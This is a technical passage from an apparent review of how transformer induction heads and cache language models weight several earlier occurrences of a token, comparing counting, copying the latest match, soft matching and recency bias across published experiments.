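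Under the independent prior and without a BOS token, a construction with a match score of 100 behaved like strict counting and did badly on short sequences. When the score followed the approximate formula, the construction did nearly as well as the best predictor. Trained transformers also smoothed their counts. Partial matches help here because every token is about equally common among them on average, which makes them a noisy substitute for a constant pseudo-count. They can't provide information about the current row, since the rows are independent.

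With a BOS token, the trained models no longer needed the substitute. The second-layer head attended to exact matches and the BOS token, and predictions were close to optimal at all positions. Using both mechanisms at full strength would smooth too much. In the four-token example, combining a match score of 3 with a BOS token weighted as heavily as four matches gives B a probability of 0.48, below the optimal 0.50.

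Under the hierarchical prior, where partial matches are informative, the heads kept attending to them even when a BOS token was available.

| Prior | BOS token | Where the trained head attends | Why this helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | No | Exact and partial matches | Partial matches stand in for pseudo-counts |
| Independent | Yes | Exact matches and the BOS token | The BOS token supplies the pseudo-counts |
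| Hierarchical | Yes | Exact and partial matches | Similar contexts have similar continuations |

This pattern is good evidence that the spread of attention is learned rather than left over from incomplete training. However, the attention plots show individual sequences. In the simplified model trained without a BOS token, the first-layer heads started out as copying heads, so that run mainly tests what the second layer learns. On the hierarchical task, the standard transformer also developed one head for the previous token and one for the token two back.

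On the hierarchical task, with sequences of 32 to 1,024 tokens, all three kinds of model had about the same loss, and all clearly beat add-α smoothing with any of the constants tested. The construction had only two trainable numbers, β_1 and β_2, so soft matching is enough to account for the standard transformer's performance. Because the baselines used fixed pseudo-counts, the comparison doesn't show how close any of the models came to the best possible prediction.

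### Agreement on the latest token counts for more

In the models trained under the hierarchical prior, β_1 was larger than β_2. If the current context is "B A", an earlier "C A" therefore gets more weight than an earlier "B C". This fits how the chains were generated, because "B A" and "C A" share a parent row, whereas "B A" and "B C" generally don't. D'Angelo and colleagues offer this as an interpretation and don't prove that the ordering is optimal.

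The larger weight depends on which token within the context matches, not on how long ago that context occurred, so it is not a recency bias. In the construction, an earlier "C A" gets the same weight whether it is three or three hundred tokens back, because the second layer has no positional term for ordinary matches. The standard transformer had learnable positional biases and could have favoured recent occurrences, but a construction without that preference matched its performance.

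Soft matching makes recency bias harder to measure in language models such as Mistral-7B, where the length of the match also affects which occurrence the model copies from. If the latest occurrence shares more preceding words with the current context than earlier ones do, a head with no recency bias will still give it extra weight.

### Unseen tokens in deeper transformers

When the current token is new, soft matching with one-token contexts and no BOS token gives all positions equal weight, so it predicts each token with a probability equal to its overall frequency so far. Feder and Urbanke tested this situation by comparing a predictor based on token counts alone with eight-layer transformers, using the 64-state chains whose rows tend to give the same tokens high probability.

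Predicting from token counts did almost as well as the Bayesian optimum when the rows stayed fairly close to the shared preference. When the rows departed from it strongly, token-count prediction had a loss 0.211 bits above the optimum after 64 tokens, compared with 0.012 bits for the transformer. In chains without a shared preference, predicting from token counts was worse than guessing uniformly.

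The deeper models therefore pooled evidence across contexts better than a single soft-matching head's fallback would allow. Feder and Urbanke attribute part of this pooling to the feed-forward layers, but they measured losses and didn't trace the circuit. The construction by D'Angelo and colleagues has no feed-forward layers, so attention alone can do some smoothing. How attention and feed-forward layers divide the smoothing in a larger transformer remains open.

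## Which rule predicts ordinary text better

Counting is the best rule for a random Markov chain because the transition probabilities stay fixed within a sequence. In ordinary text these probabilities change, and the faster they change, the more weight the rule should give to recent occurrences.

### How a document differs from a fixed chain

Topics shift within a document. Kuhn (1988), in *Speech Recognition and the Frequency of Recently Used Words*, suggested that people spend most of their time in "islands" of vocabulary, with brief transitions between them. The word after "interest" may usually be "rates" in one part of a newspaper and "in" in another.

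Names and titles can change more abruptly. A company history might use "chief executive Jones" for ten chapters and "chief executive Smith" once Jones retires. A model that counts would keep predicting Jones until Smith had as many mentions, while a model that copies the latest match would switch to Smith after one mention. But if a chapter discusses both people, copying will often predict the wrong name.

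Most word pairs in a document also occur only once or twice. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found no repeated pair in over 95% of web-text passages of 4, 8 or 16 tokens, though passages of 1,024 tokens almost always contained one. With only one earlier occurrence, the weighting rule makes no difference, and the prediction depends on how far to trust that one observation.

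### Discounting old continuations

Suppose that between consecutive visits to token A, a new distribution over continuations replaces the old one with probability h. An observation from i visits back still comes from the current distribution if no replacement has happened since, which has probability (1 − h)^i.

These probabilities can serve as approximate weights for the continuations B, B, B, C. With h = 0.3, C has a weight of 0.7, and the three Bs have weights of 0.49, 0.343 and 0.240, from latest to earliest. After normalisation, B has a total weight of 0.61 and C has 0.39. With h = 0.5, C has 0.53 and B has 0.47. The two are equal when h is about 0.46.

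The weights ignore what the continuations reveal about the changes. A C after three Bs is itself a sign that the distribution has changed. Suppose B and C are the only possible continuations, and each new distribution gives B a probability drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Bayes' rule then gives the exact predictions on the right:

| h | B and C, approximate weights | B and C, exact |
|---|---|---|
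| 0 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.67, 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.71, 0.29 | 0.57, 0.43 |
| 0.3 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.48, 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.47, 0.53 | 0.46, 0.54 |

In the exact calculation, C becomes more likely than B at an h of about 0.24. A head that weights occurrences only by age can't make this adjustment, because it discounts the Bs by the same amount whether or not the latest continuation differs from them.

This model discounts by visits, whereas a positional penalty such as ALiBi discounts by tokens. The two agree if visits are evenly spaced. In the earlier worked example, with a penalty of 0.05 per token and a visit every ten tokens, the weights correspond to an h of about 0.39. Discounting by tokens is the better approximation if the chance that the topic has changed depends on how much text has passed, not on how often A has occurred.

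The model also assumes that old distributions never return. In a novel that alternates between two households, an old occurrence from the current household can predict the next token better than a recent one from the other household. In such text, a predictor needs a good matching rule more than a recency bias.

### Cache language models

Long before transformers existed, speech recognition researchers measured how much recent words help predict the next one. A cache language model takes a fixed model trained on a large body of text and averages its predictions with probabilities computed from recent words.

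The usual measure of success is perplexity. If a model gives the n words of a test text the probabilities p_1, …, p_n, its perplexity is

(p_1 × … × p_n)^(−1/n)

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean probability that a model gives to the words in a text. A model that gave every word a probability of 1/100 would have a perplexity of 100. Lower values are better. The natural logarithm of perplexity is the average loss in nats.

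Kuhn (1988), in *A Cache-Based Natural Language Model for Speech Recognition*, kept a separate cache for each part of speech. Each cache held up to 200 words and weighted them equally. On a varied sample of published British English, the caches reduced perplexity from 332 to 107. Kuhn and de Mori (1990) presented the model in a journal article with the same title.

Much of that gain probably arose because the fixed model was weak. It predicted the next part of speech from those of the two preceding words, then estimated each word's probability from its frequency within that part of speech. Its training text had fewer than 400,000 words.

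In preliminary tests, Kuhn found that a singular common noun was already in its cache of recent words 25.8% of the time, and a preposition 64.7% of the time. The average probability of the correct noun rose by a factor of 2.3 when the noun cache had 20% of the weight, but fell by a factor of 1.5 when it had 90%. Recent words therefore helped only as a supplement to general knowledge of the language.

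A cache with equal weights counts a recent word the same as an older one. In *Language Model Adaptation Using Mixtures and an Exponentially Decaying Cache* (1997), Clarkson and Robinson compared such a cache with one that multiplies the weight of a word d positions back by exp(−αd). Their fixed model was a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. They trained it on 90% of the British National Corpus, a collection of 100 million words, and tested it on text from the rest.

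| Cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 165.52 |
| Last 50 words, equal weights | 152.59 |
| Last 200 words, equal weights | 145.83 |
| Last 500 words, equal weights | 144.73 |
| Last 2,000 words, equal weights | 145.56 |
| Exponential decay, α = 0.005 | 141.75 |

The best equal-weight cache lowers the loss by 0.134 nats per word, and decay lowers it by another 0.021. Giving recent words more weight therefore helps, but most of the benefit comes from having a cache at all. The equal-weight cache also has a crude recency bias, since it ignores everything before its window.

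The best decay rate was slow, with a continuation's weight halving about every 139 words. For the continuations B, B, B, C at distances of 40, 30, 20 and 10 words, this rate would give B a probability of 0.73, close to the 0.75 from counting. At ten times those distances, B's probability would be 0.545.

However, Clarkson and Robinson's cache raises the probability of every recent word, whatever the current word is, so its decay rate shows how quickly vocabulary goes out of date. The link between "executive" and "Jones" could go out of date at a different rate. Other researchers built caches that count only what followed earlier occurrences of the last word or two, as statistical induction heads do, and these predicted text better than single-word caches.

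### A cache that matches by similarity

In *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache* (2016), Grave, Joulin and Usunier added a looser matching rule. Their fixed model was a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and summarises the text so far in a vector called the hidden state. The cache stores each hidden state h_i together with the word that came next. To predict the word after the current state h_t, it computes

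p_cache(w) ∝ sum of exp(θ × h_t · h_i) over all stored i where the next word was w

This is softmax attention over earlier positions, as in an induction head, but it matches on the whole hidden state instead of a record of the previous token. With θ = 0, all positions get equal weight and the cache predicts overall word frequencies. A large θ concentrates the weight on the most similar states. Distance doesn't appear in the formula, so equally similar states get equal weight however old they are.

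On wikitext2, a small set of Wikipedia articles, a cache of 100 words lowered perplexity from 99.3 to 81.6, and a cache of 2,000 words lowered it to 68.9. With about 50 times as much training text, perplexity fell from 48.7 without a cache to 44.8 with the smaller cache and 40.8 with the larger one.

These results show that a model can use distant words without an explicit recency bias, but they don't show that counting predicts text better than copying. The most recent good match is often more than 100 words back, so a larger cache would help a copying model too. Hidden states from nearby passages may also be more alike, which would favour recent words indirectly.

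Grave and colleagues also tested the cache on LAMBADA, a set of passages from novels whose last word people can guess from the whole passage but not from the last sentence alone. The cache reduced perplexity from 4,088 to 138. On a control set, it raised perplexity from 94 to 129. The target word appeared earlier in more than 83% of the LAMBADA passages, but in only 14% of the control passages. The cache's share of the prediction was fixed, so the model couldn't rely on it less where repetition was unlikely. Changing how the cache weights its matches wouldn't fix this.

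*Unbounded cache model for online language modeling with open vocabulary* (Grave, Cisse and Joulin, 2017) extended the store to millions of hidden states. The larger store significantly improved predictions on kinds of text unlike the training data, which suggests that very old occurrences can still help if the matching rule selects the right ones.

### Training data for which copying is enough

A transformer learns its weighting rule from data, and on some data different rules predict equally well. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) trained small models on sequences of characters. Most characters followed transition probabilities estimated from Shakespeare, which were the same in every sequence. Within a sequence, each of a few trigger characters was always followed by the same character, which was usually chosen at random and changed from one sequence to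 the next.

*Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) compares these triggers to words in texts on a particular theme, where "Kedavra" often follows "Avada" and "network" typically follows "neural". It adds that ordinary bigram sequences often lack this consistent repetition, which keeps induction heads from emerging. That makes sense if all sequences share the same transition probabilities, because a model can memorise those probabilities. Induction heads did form on the random chains of Edelman and colleagues, which also had inconsistent continuations but whose probabilities changed with every sequence.

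After a trigger's first occurrence, two-layer models predicted its continuation with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same characters in every sequence, and 95% when they varied. One-layer models reached about 55%. Any division of attention among a trigger's earlier occurrences gives the right answer.

Training may even favour the earliest occurrences for a time. In a simplified version of the model, the previous-token head learned to work at the first 64 positions much faster than at later ones. Bietti and colleagues think this is because the circuit only needs the first appearance of each trigger, which usually comes early in the sequence.

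When the triggers varied, the induction head responded to every repeated character, including those whose continuations followed the Shakespeare probabilities. The rest of the model often used the head's output, but tended to rely on the Shakespeare probabilities when they already ranked the retrieved character among the most likely.

### How often pairs repeat, and how reliably

Aoyama and colleagues measured two properties of text that affect whether induction heads form. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same context window. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same continuation as an earlier occurrence.

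Their example is the sequence A B C D E F A B E F. The last four tokens are repeats, so frequency is 4/10. A precedes B both times, and E precedes F both times, but the second B precedes E instead of C, and the second F ends the sequence. Reliability is therefore 2/4.

They trained 60 two-layer models, each on a different combination of the two values. The text came from a Markov chain with word-pair statistics taken from web pages, and the second half of each 64-token sequence had to meet the chosen frequency and reliability. The outcome was the highest induction score of any head, which comes from the usual test on a repeated random sequence. They fitted a curve for the boundary between success and failure:

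reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

| Frequency | Reliability at the boundary |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 0.05 | 0.48 |
| 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |

Reliability had more than twice the effect of frequency in the fitted model. Induction heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not with the values swapped, even though repeated pairs were equally common in both cases. At a reliability of 0.1, they never formed.

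Induction heads seem to need less reliability in natural text than the curve fitted by Aoyama and colleagues predicts. Heads failed to form in models trained on web text with context windows of 16 tokens or fewer, and were weak at best with 32. From the statistics of these windows, Aoyama and colleagues guess that the thresholds are between 0.1 and 0.2 for frequency and between 0.1 and 0.15 for reliability. At those frequencies, their curve would require a reliability of about 0.29 to 0.37.

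One possible reason is that every token in the artificial text has the same reliability, whereas real text mixes names, which have very predictable continuations, with words like "the", which have many possible continuations. Other features of language may also help. In fully synthetic text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed only when a few words were very common and most were rare, and when words fell into categories with similar continuations.

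These experiments don't show how the heads weight conflicting continuations. Such conflicts are rare in the repeated-sequence test, and neither counting nor copying the latest match has a particular advantage on the artificial text. When the text's generator repeats a pair, it samples from the continuations already seen according to their probabilities in web text, regardless of how often or how recently each has occurred in the sequence.

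Reliability also ignores the order of continuations. Suppose A occurs six times in each of two documents, followed by B, B, B, C, C, C in the first and B, C, B, C, B, C in the second. A's reliability is 0.8 in both. In the first document, copying the latest match predicts four of the last five continuations correctly, while counting gives the correct token an average probability of 0.53. In the second, copying gets all five wrong, while counting gives the correct token an average probability of 0.35.

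## Testing induction heads in language models with one and with several earlier occurrences

The best weighting rule depends on the text, so researchers have to measure which one a language model's heads follow. In experiments with several earlier occurrences of the same token, some heads behaved like counters and others favoured the latest match, sometimes in the same layer.

### A circuit in small models, a label in larger ones

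Elhage and colleagues identified induction heads from the weights of a two-layer model without feed-forward layers. They first found which second-layer heads formed their keys from a previous-token head's output, then checked two matrices computed from each of those heads' weights. One determines which stored predecessors match the current token, and the other determines which logits rise when the head attends to a token. Both matrices had strongly positive eigenvalues, as expected if they match each token with itself.

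This kind of analysis is much harder in large models, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. A head qualifies if it does two things:

- Prefix matching: it attends to the token that would come next if the sequence repeated.
- Copying: its output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

Using random tokens rules out help from grammar or familiar phrases. In small attention-only models, the behavioural scores agreed well with measures based on the weights. But a head deep in a large model can meet the definition even if nobody has traced how it finds its matches. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the evidence from large models as primarily behavioural, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the mechanism becomes more complex with more layers and feed-forward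 blocks.

Tests on random text may also miss what a head usually does. A head that uses grammar or meaning in ordinary text might switch to plain induction when repetition is the only pattern available. For example, one of the induction heads that Olsson and colleagues examined also helps with translation, which a test on random tokens could not have shown.

### The induction score and its blind spot

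The induction score measures prefix matching. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, define it for a sequence of N tokens that appears twice in a row:

I = 1/(N − 1) × sum of a_(i, i−N+1) for i from N + 1 to 2N − 1

Here a_(i, j) is the attention weight from position i to position j. In the sequence A B C D E A B C D E, N is 5. The second A is at position 6, so the formula uses the attention weight from position 6 to position 2, which holds B. A score of 1 means the head always puts all its attention on the continuation.

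If no token repeats within a copy, each token in the second copy has exactly one earlier occurrence. A head can therefore score 1 whether it counts all the matches, copies the latest match or copies the first.

The score doesn't show which matching rule a head uses either. After the first few tokens of the second copy, the earlier position that matches the current token also matches the last two tokens and the last five, so a head that compares single tokens can get the same score as one that compares long contexts.

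With more copies, the rules make different predictions about how a head divides its attention among the earlier matches, but the usual scores depend only on the combined attention those matches get. Olsson and colleagues used four copies of 25 random tokens and averaged the attention to continuations over all earlier copies. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) uses four copies of 50 tokens and adds up each token's attention to its earlier matches before averaging. *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025) divides the attention on all matching positions by the total attention.

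For example, suppose a token has occurred once in each of six earlier copies and a head attends only to the six continuations:

| Weighting rule | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Copy 5 | Copy 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Weight doubles with each copy | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1 |
| Copying the latest match | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
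| Copying the first match | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A pooled score uses only the last column.

Recency bias can still affect the two-copy score indirectly, because a longer sequence puts the match further away. Suppose a match scores 10 points above other positions, and every position loses 0.05 points per token of distance. With two copies of 25 tokens, the head's induction score is above 0.99. With 128 tokens it is about 0.65, and with the 1,000 tokens that Bajaj and colleagues used it is practically zero. A low score on a long sequence could therefore reflect recency bias rather than an inability to do induction.

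Cut-offs don't transfer easily between studies either. Fittschen and colleagues use two copies of 128 tokens and call a head an induction head if it scores above 0.3. Bajaj and colleagues report an average score of 0.54 across the heads of the base Mistral-7B model, and similar scores for most heads within a model. A typical Mistral head would therefore pass the 0.3 cut-off. Olsson and colleagues, by contrast, found a subset of heads that stood out from the rest.

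Bajaj and colleagues also tested predictions with a single earlier occurrence. They gave models a list of 500 different words in random order, then repeated one from the middle of the list. On average over 5,000 shuffles, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B gave their highest probability to the word that had followed the repeated one, and removing 100 heads with high induction scores greatly reduced this peak. Llama-3.1-8B showed only a slight preference for that word, and the base version of Mistral-7B favoured the repeated word itself. These results link high-scoring heads to induction, but every weighting rule predicts the same word when there is only one earlier occurrence.

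### How much the simple circuit explains

The simple circuit does not fully explain even two-layer models. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described a replication that replaced individual heads' attention patterns with idealised ones. Making the previous-token head attend exactly to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference between keeping and removing that head. For the induction head, attention to the first token and to exact one-token matches recovered about 65%. Adding matches on two tokens recovered another 10%.

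Redwood researchers later tested the whole circuit with causal scrubbing. This method starts from a hypothesis about which signals inside a model matter and replaces all the others with signals from an unrelated text. If the hypothesis is right, the loss should hardly change.

They studied two induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. They measured the loss only after tokens for which induction tends to help. The loss was 0.160 with the model intact and 0.213 when the two heads received their input from another text. They scored each hypothesis by how much of this 0.053 difference it recovered.

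The simple account makes three claims about an induction head. Its query depends only on the current token, its key only on what the previous-token head has stored, and its value only on the token it attends to. Tested separately, these claims recovered 51%, 79% and 90% of the difference. Together they recovered 35%. The researchers then added further signals:

| Hypothesis | Loss difference recovered |
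|---|---|
| Simple circuit | 35% |
| Also includes the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 62% |
| Queries and keys also use the last three positions | 76% |
| Also allows for first-layer heads that attend to copies of the current token | 86% |
| Also allows for exceptions in the previous-token head, such as after "a" or "an" | 89% |

The 35% means that the heads rely on signals the simple account leaves out, but not that the circuit explains about a third of what they do. These percentages are not true fractions, since a hypothesis can recover more than 100% or less than 0%. *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023), also from Redwood, refined the explanation of induction heads with a related method that tests which paths through a network carry a behaviour.

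None of these hypotheses specifies how a head should divide its attention among several good matches. The results are more informative about the matching rule, since the gains from using three positions and from two-token matches in the replication both suggest that even these small models compare more than one token.

### One phrase, seven copies

Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, examined how heads divide their attention among several matches. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* repeated seven times. Starting from a clear induction head, head 4 in layer 15, they looked for heads with similar attention patterns and found a cluster in the same layer. Four of them behaved as follows:

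| Head in layer 15 | Where it attends | Closest weighting rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly the latest repetition | Copying the latest match |
| 4 | All earlier repetitions about equally | Counting |
| 6 | Mostly the first repetition | Copying the first match |
| 7 | All earlier repetitions about equally, including tokens around the continuation | Counting, with attention spread more widely |

A single layer can thus contain heads that come close to following each of the three rules. If other models are similar, it is too simple to describe language models either as copying the latest match or as counting. The model's predictions depend on how much each head contributes.

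The evidence is attention maps for one phrase in one layer of one model. Saanum and Schulz describe the patterns in words and pictures but don't give the attention weights, so the strength of each preference is uncertain. Head 1 might put 60% or 95% of its attention on the latest repetition.

The repetitions also differ in how much of their preceding text matches the current token's. A token in the seventh copy shares five full copies of preceding text with its counterpart in the sixth, but only the beginning of the phrase with its counterpart in the first. A head that compared very long contexts would therefore favour the latest copy even without a recency bias. However, it could only distinguish the second copy from the sixth by comparing contexts longer than the whole phrase, so a recency bias seems the more likely explanation for head 1. A preference for longer matches can't explain why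 head 6 favours the first copy, which has the shortest match. But the model processes only the first copy without having seen the phrase before, so that copy's vectors may differ from the others in ways that lead the head to attend to it.

The experiment's main limitation for studying counting is that every copy has the same continuations, so all three rules predict the same next token. Head 4 has the equal weights that counting requires, but the experiment doesn't show that it estimates frequencies.

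Testing whether an induction head tracks the frequencies of different continuations would require some copies to have a different continuation after an equally good match. Saanum and Schulz measured only attention, so one would also have to check that the head's output changes the model's predictions in proportion to those frequencies.

### A scrambled copy

In a second experiment, Saanum and Schulz shuffled the tokens of the third repetition. The shuffled copy still contained every token of the phrase, but each was generally followed by a different token than in the original phrase.

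In the seventh repetition, heads 4 and 7 had almost stopped attending to the scrambled copy. If head 4 matched only on the current token and weighted all matches equally, it would still have given that copy one sixth of its attention. Unlike the statistical induction heads in the Markov-chain experiments, head 4 therefore doesn't count every token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

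Saanum and Schulz describe this as the heads learning to ignore the scrambled copy. A fixed matching rule that compares more than one token could produce the same result. In an intact copy, the token before the current one also matches, but in the scrambled copy it usually doesn't. Suppose a head used soft matching and added 3 to a match's score for each of the last two tokens that agreed. A match on both tokens would then have about 20 times the weight of a match on the current token alone, and the scrambled copy would get only about 1% of the attention on the six continuations. The head would still give equal weight to matches with the same score.

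The experiment is less informative about the other two heads. Head 6 mostly attends to the first copy, so scrambling the third could reduce its attention there only slightly. For head 1, the critical case is the fourth repetition, where the latest copy is the scrambled one. If head 1 kept attending to that copy, it would be favoring recency over match quality, but Saanum and Schulz single out only heads 4 and 7.

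### Three interleaved orderings

Saanum and Schulz then made three scrambled versions of the phrase, A, B and C, and showed each three times in a mixed order, such as A, B, A, C, B, C, A, B, C. All three versions contain the same tokens, so the right continuation of a token depends on which version it is in.

In the last C of this example, each token has eight earlier occurrences, two of them in earlier Cs. A head that weighted all eight equally would put a quarter of its attention on continuations from the right version, and one that gave the other versions no weight would put all of it there. Most of the induction heads gave more weight to the right version. Head 7 spread its attention across versions during the first three phrases, but after that its pattern was close to the ideal one.

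Saanum and Schulz suggest that this change reflects adaptive learning, perhaps driven by a prediction error signal. However, a head has few chances to discriminate at the start of the sequence. In the order above, the first phrase has nothing before it, the second follows only a different version, and the third is preceded by a copy of its own version. If the sequence began A, B, C, none of these three phrases would have an earlier copy. A head with a fixed preference for longer matches would also spread its attention over partial matches until better ones appeared.

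The experiment reveals more about how heads match context than about how they weight several matches. At the last C, there are two earlier Cs with equally good local context. Testing weighting would mean comparing how much attention a head gives each of them, which the general preference for the right version doesn't show.

### The same ability in other models

A larger follow-up supports the finding that some heads use context to choose among matches. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) made four orderings of eight random tokens and repeated each ordering eight times in mixed order, so each token occurred 32 times in a 256-token sequence. They used the two-copy score to find induction heads, then tested whether these heads attended to continuations from the right ordering.

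Some heads did, mostly in later layers, while others in earlier layers did not. Saanum and colleagues call the first group adaptive and the second static. They found adaptive heads in three sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and in four other models. Heads can therefore get the same label from the standard test but respond very differently when a token has several continuations.

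Saanum and colleagues also traced part of the mechanism in Qwen2.5-1.5B. When they switched off a previous-token head in layer 13, an induction head in layer 14 still attended mostly to tokens that had followed the current one, but it almost completely lost its ability to choose the right ordering. If the layer-13 head had supplied only the identity of the previous token, removing it should have damaged the basic match. They propose that a chain of such heads passes information forward one position at a time, so each position accumulates a longer record of the tokens before it. An induction head can then compare longer contexts, which changes its matching rule.

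Ordinary language sometimes requires matching on meaning. In one prompt, a traveller sees the Alamo in San Antonio and the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, then recalls the Alamo and how much they liked "San". The words just before the last "San" don't identify the city, but the Alamo does. An adaptive head in layer 19 attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", the more recent continuation. A static head in layer 2 attended about equally to both.

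Counting predicts the static head's even split between the two different continuations. But each continuation had occurred only once before the final "San", so the prompt doesn't test whether a more frequent continuation gets more attention. Saanum and colleagues extended the test to 32 prompts, made from 16 texts with the order of the two examples reversed in half the prompts. On average, static heads showed no preference for the correct continuation. This average is weaker evidence of equal weighting than the single prompt, because a head that always attended to the latest continuation would be right in half the prompts and wrong in the other half, and so would also show no preference on average.

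## Seven language models given one token with many different continuations

The "San" prompts gave a head two possible continuations. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025) used up to forty in *Beyond Semantics* and measured the models' predictions instead of attention.

### The prompt and the predictions

Each prompt consists of N blocks, and each block is the same token, the anchor, followed by ten new random tokens. The anchor then appears once more, and the model predicts the next token. With three random tokens per block instead of ten, a prompt could read "A k d f A m t w A h s b A". The continuations k, m and h all match equally well, because the tokens before each A are random.

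Some tokens are more probable than others in any context, so Bajaj and colleagues averaged over 5,000 prompts for each condition, with new anchors and random tokens each time. Because the tokens at every position come from the same pool, any difference between the first and last continuations that remains after averaging must come from their positions.

Four of the seven models tested are instruction-tuned transformers: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The other three, Mamba, Falcon-Mamba and Recurrent-Gemma, are state-space or recurrent models, which compress earlier text into a state of fixed size. Mamba and Falcon-Mamba have no attention heads.

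If one head made the prediction alone and attended only to the continuations, the rules would give these probabilities:

| Weighting rule | N = 3, first | N = 3, latest | N = 10, first | N = 10, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Penalty of 0.05 per token | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.003 | 0.42 |
| Copying the latest match | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Successive continuations are 11 tokens apart, so even a mild penalty would give the last of ten continuations about 140 times as much weight as the first.

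### Peaks at every continuation, with different position biases

All seven models gave the continuations more probability than the random tokens around them. These peaks in probability appeared after early, middle and late occurrences of the anchor, so pure copying of the latest match cannot describe the average prediction.

The heights of the peaks depended on position, and the models differed:

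- Mistral mostly favoured late continuations, a recency bias.
- Falcon-Mamba favoured early ones, a primacy bias.
- Gemma favoured continuations in the middle of the prompt when N was small and later ones when N was large.
- Recurrent-Gemma favoured both ends over the middle.

Mistral's bias also changed with spacing. With ten occurrences, its highest peak was in the middle when the gaps were ten tokens long and moved to the end as they grew to thirty. A fixed penalty on distance can't produce a peak in the middle, because it always penalizes the latest continuation least. Several heads with different biases could, as could a single head whose preference for position isn't a simple function of distance.

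Bajaj and colleagues suggest that attention sinks add to primacy by drawing attention towards early tokens. But Falcon-Mamba, which has no attention, also shows primacy. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) trained models to recall lists in any order. A recurrent model that generated one token at a time recalled the beginning best, while T5, whose encoder reads the whole input in both directions, showed no such preference. This suggests that primacy comes from processing text strictly from left to right.

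Equal average peaks would still be weak evidence of counting. Suppose a model copied only one continuation in each prompt, and the random tokens determined which one. Over 5,000 prompts, every continuation would get the same average probability, just as if the model had divided its prediction equally each time. Distinguishing these cases requires predictions for individual prompts.

The test also can't show whether a model is sensitive to frequency, because every continuation occurs once, apart from chance repeats. A model that spreads its prediction over everything that followed the anchor might still give no extra probability to a continuation that had occurred three times.

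### How small the probabilities are

Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) published a revised version of *Beyond Semantics* with plots of the continuations' probabilities. The scales of these plots allow only rough readings:

| Model | N = 3 | N = 10 | N = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.0008 |
| Mistral | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| Qwen | 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.0005 |
| Gemma | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.0002 |
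| Mamba | 0.01 | 0.0008 | 0.0003 |
| Falcon-Mamba | 0.006 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 |
| Recurrent-Gemma | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |
| Counting alone | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.025 |

With three occurrences, Gemma gave the continuations about 30% of the probability in total and Llama about 1%. With forty, Mistral gave them roughly 12% and Gemma less than 1%.

Llama's peaks are also low compared with the surrounding probabilities. With ten occurrences, random tokens that never followed the anchor had an average probability of about 0.0008, and the highest continuation had about 0.0012. In Gemma with forty occurrences, the highest plotted probability is about 0.001, several times that of the continuations, so the token in at least one other position apparently had a higher probability than any continuation.

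Counting alone would make each continuation's probability fall about 13-fold between N = 3 and N = 40, but in Gemma it fell by a factor of several hundred. Some of the missing probability may have gone to the anchor, which Bajaj and colleagues left out of the plots because its repetition gave it a very high probability. The models may also have relied less on induction as the prompt grew, which would be reasonable because a token that has had forty different continuations in forty occurrences will probably have a new one next.

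These numbers describe whole models, so they don't give any head's attention weights.

### One more matching token decides between the continuations

In the second experiment, the prompt contained five short episodes separated by 200 random tokens. Each episode consisted of a context token, an anchor and a target, as in "B A H", "C A F", "X A M", "G A D" and "R A P". The prompt ended with the context token and anchor of one episode, so the correct prediction after "X A", for example, is M. Bajaj and colleagues averaged over 500 prompts for each episode.

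A head that matches only on the anchor finds five targets. Counting would give each a fifth of the head's output, and copying the latest match would always give P. A head that matches on two tokens finds only M.

The four transformers and Recurrent-Gemma gave the correct target the highest probability for most episodes. Mamba and Falcon-Mamba did worse, especially with episodes near the end of the prompt. The other four targets often had smaller peaks too.

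Soft matching would produce this pattern. If agreement on the context token added 3 to the attention score, the correct target would get about 83% of the attention on the five targets, and the other four would get about 4% each. The longer match overrides both simple rules, but the shorter matches still contribute.

The result also limits how strong a recency bias can be. The first episode is 812 tokens further from the end than the last. In a head with a penalty of 0.05 per token, a target in the first episode would lose about 41 points relative to one in the last, so the extra matching token would have to add more than 41 points to its score. If the extra token added only 3 points, the penalty would have to be below 0.004 per token for the target in the first episode to score higher.

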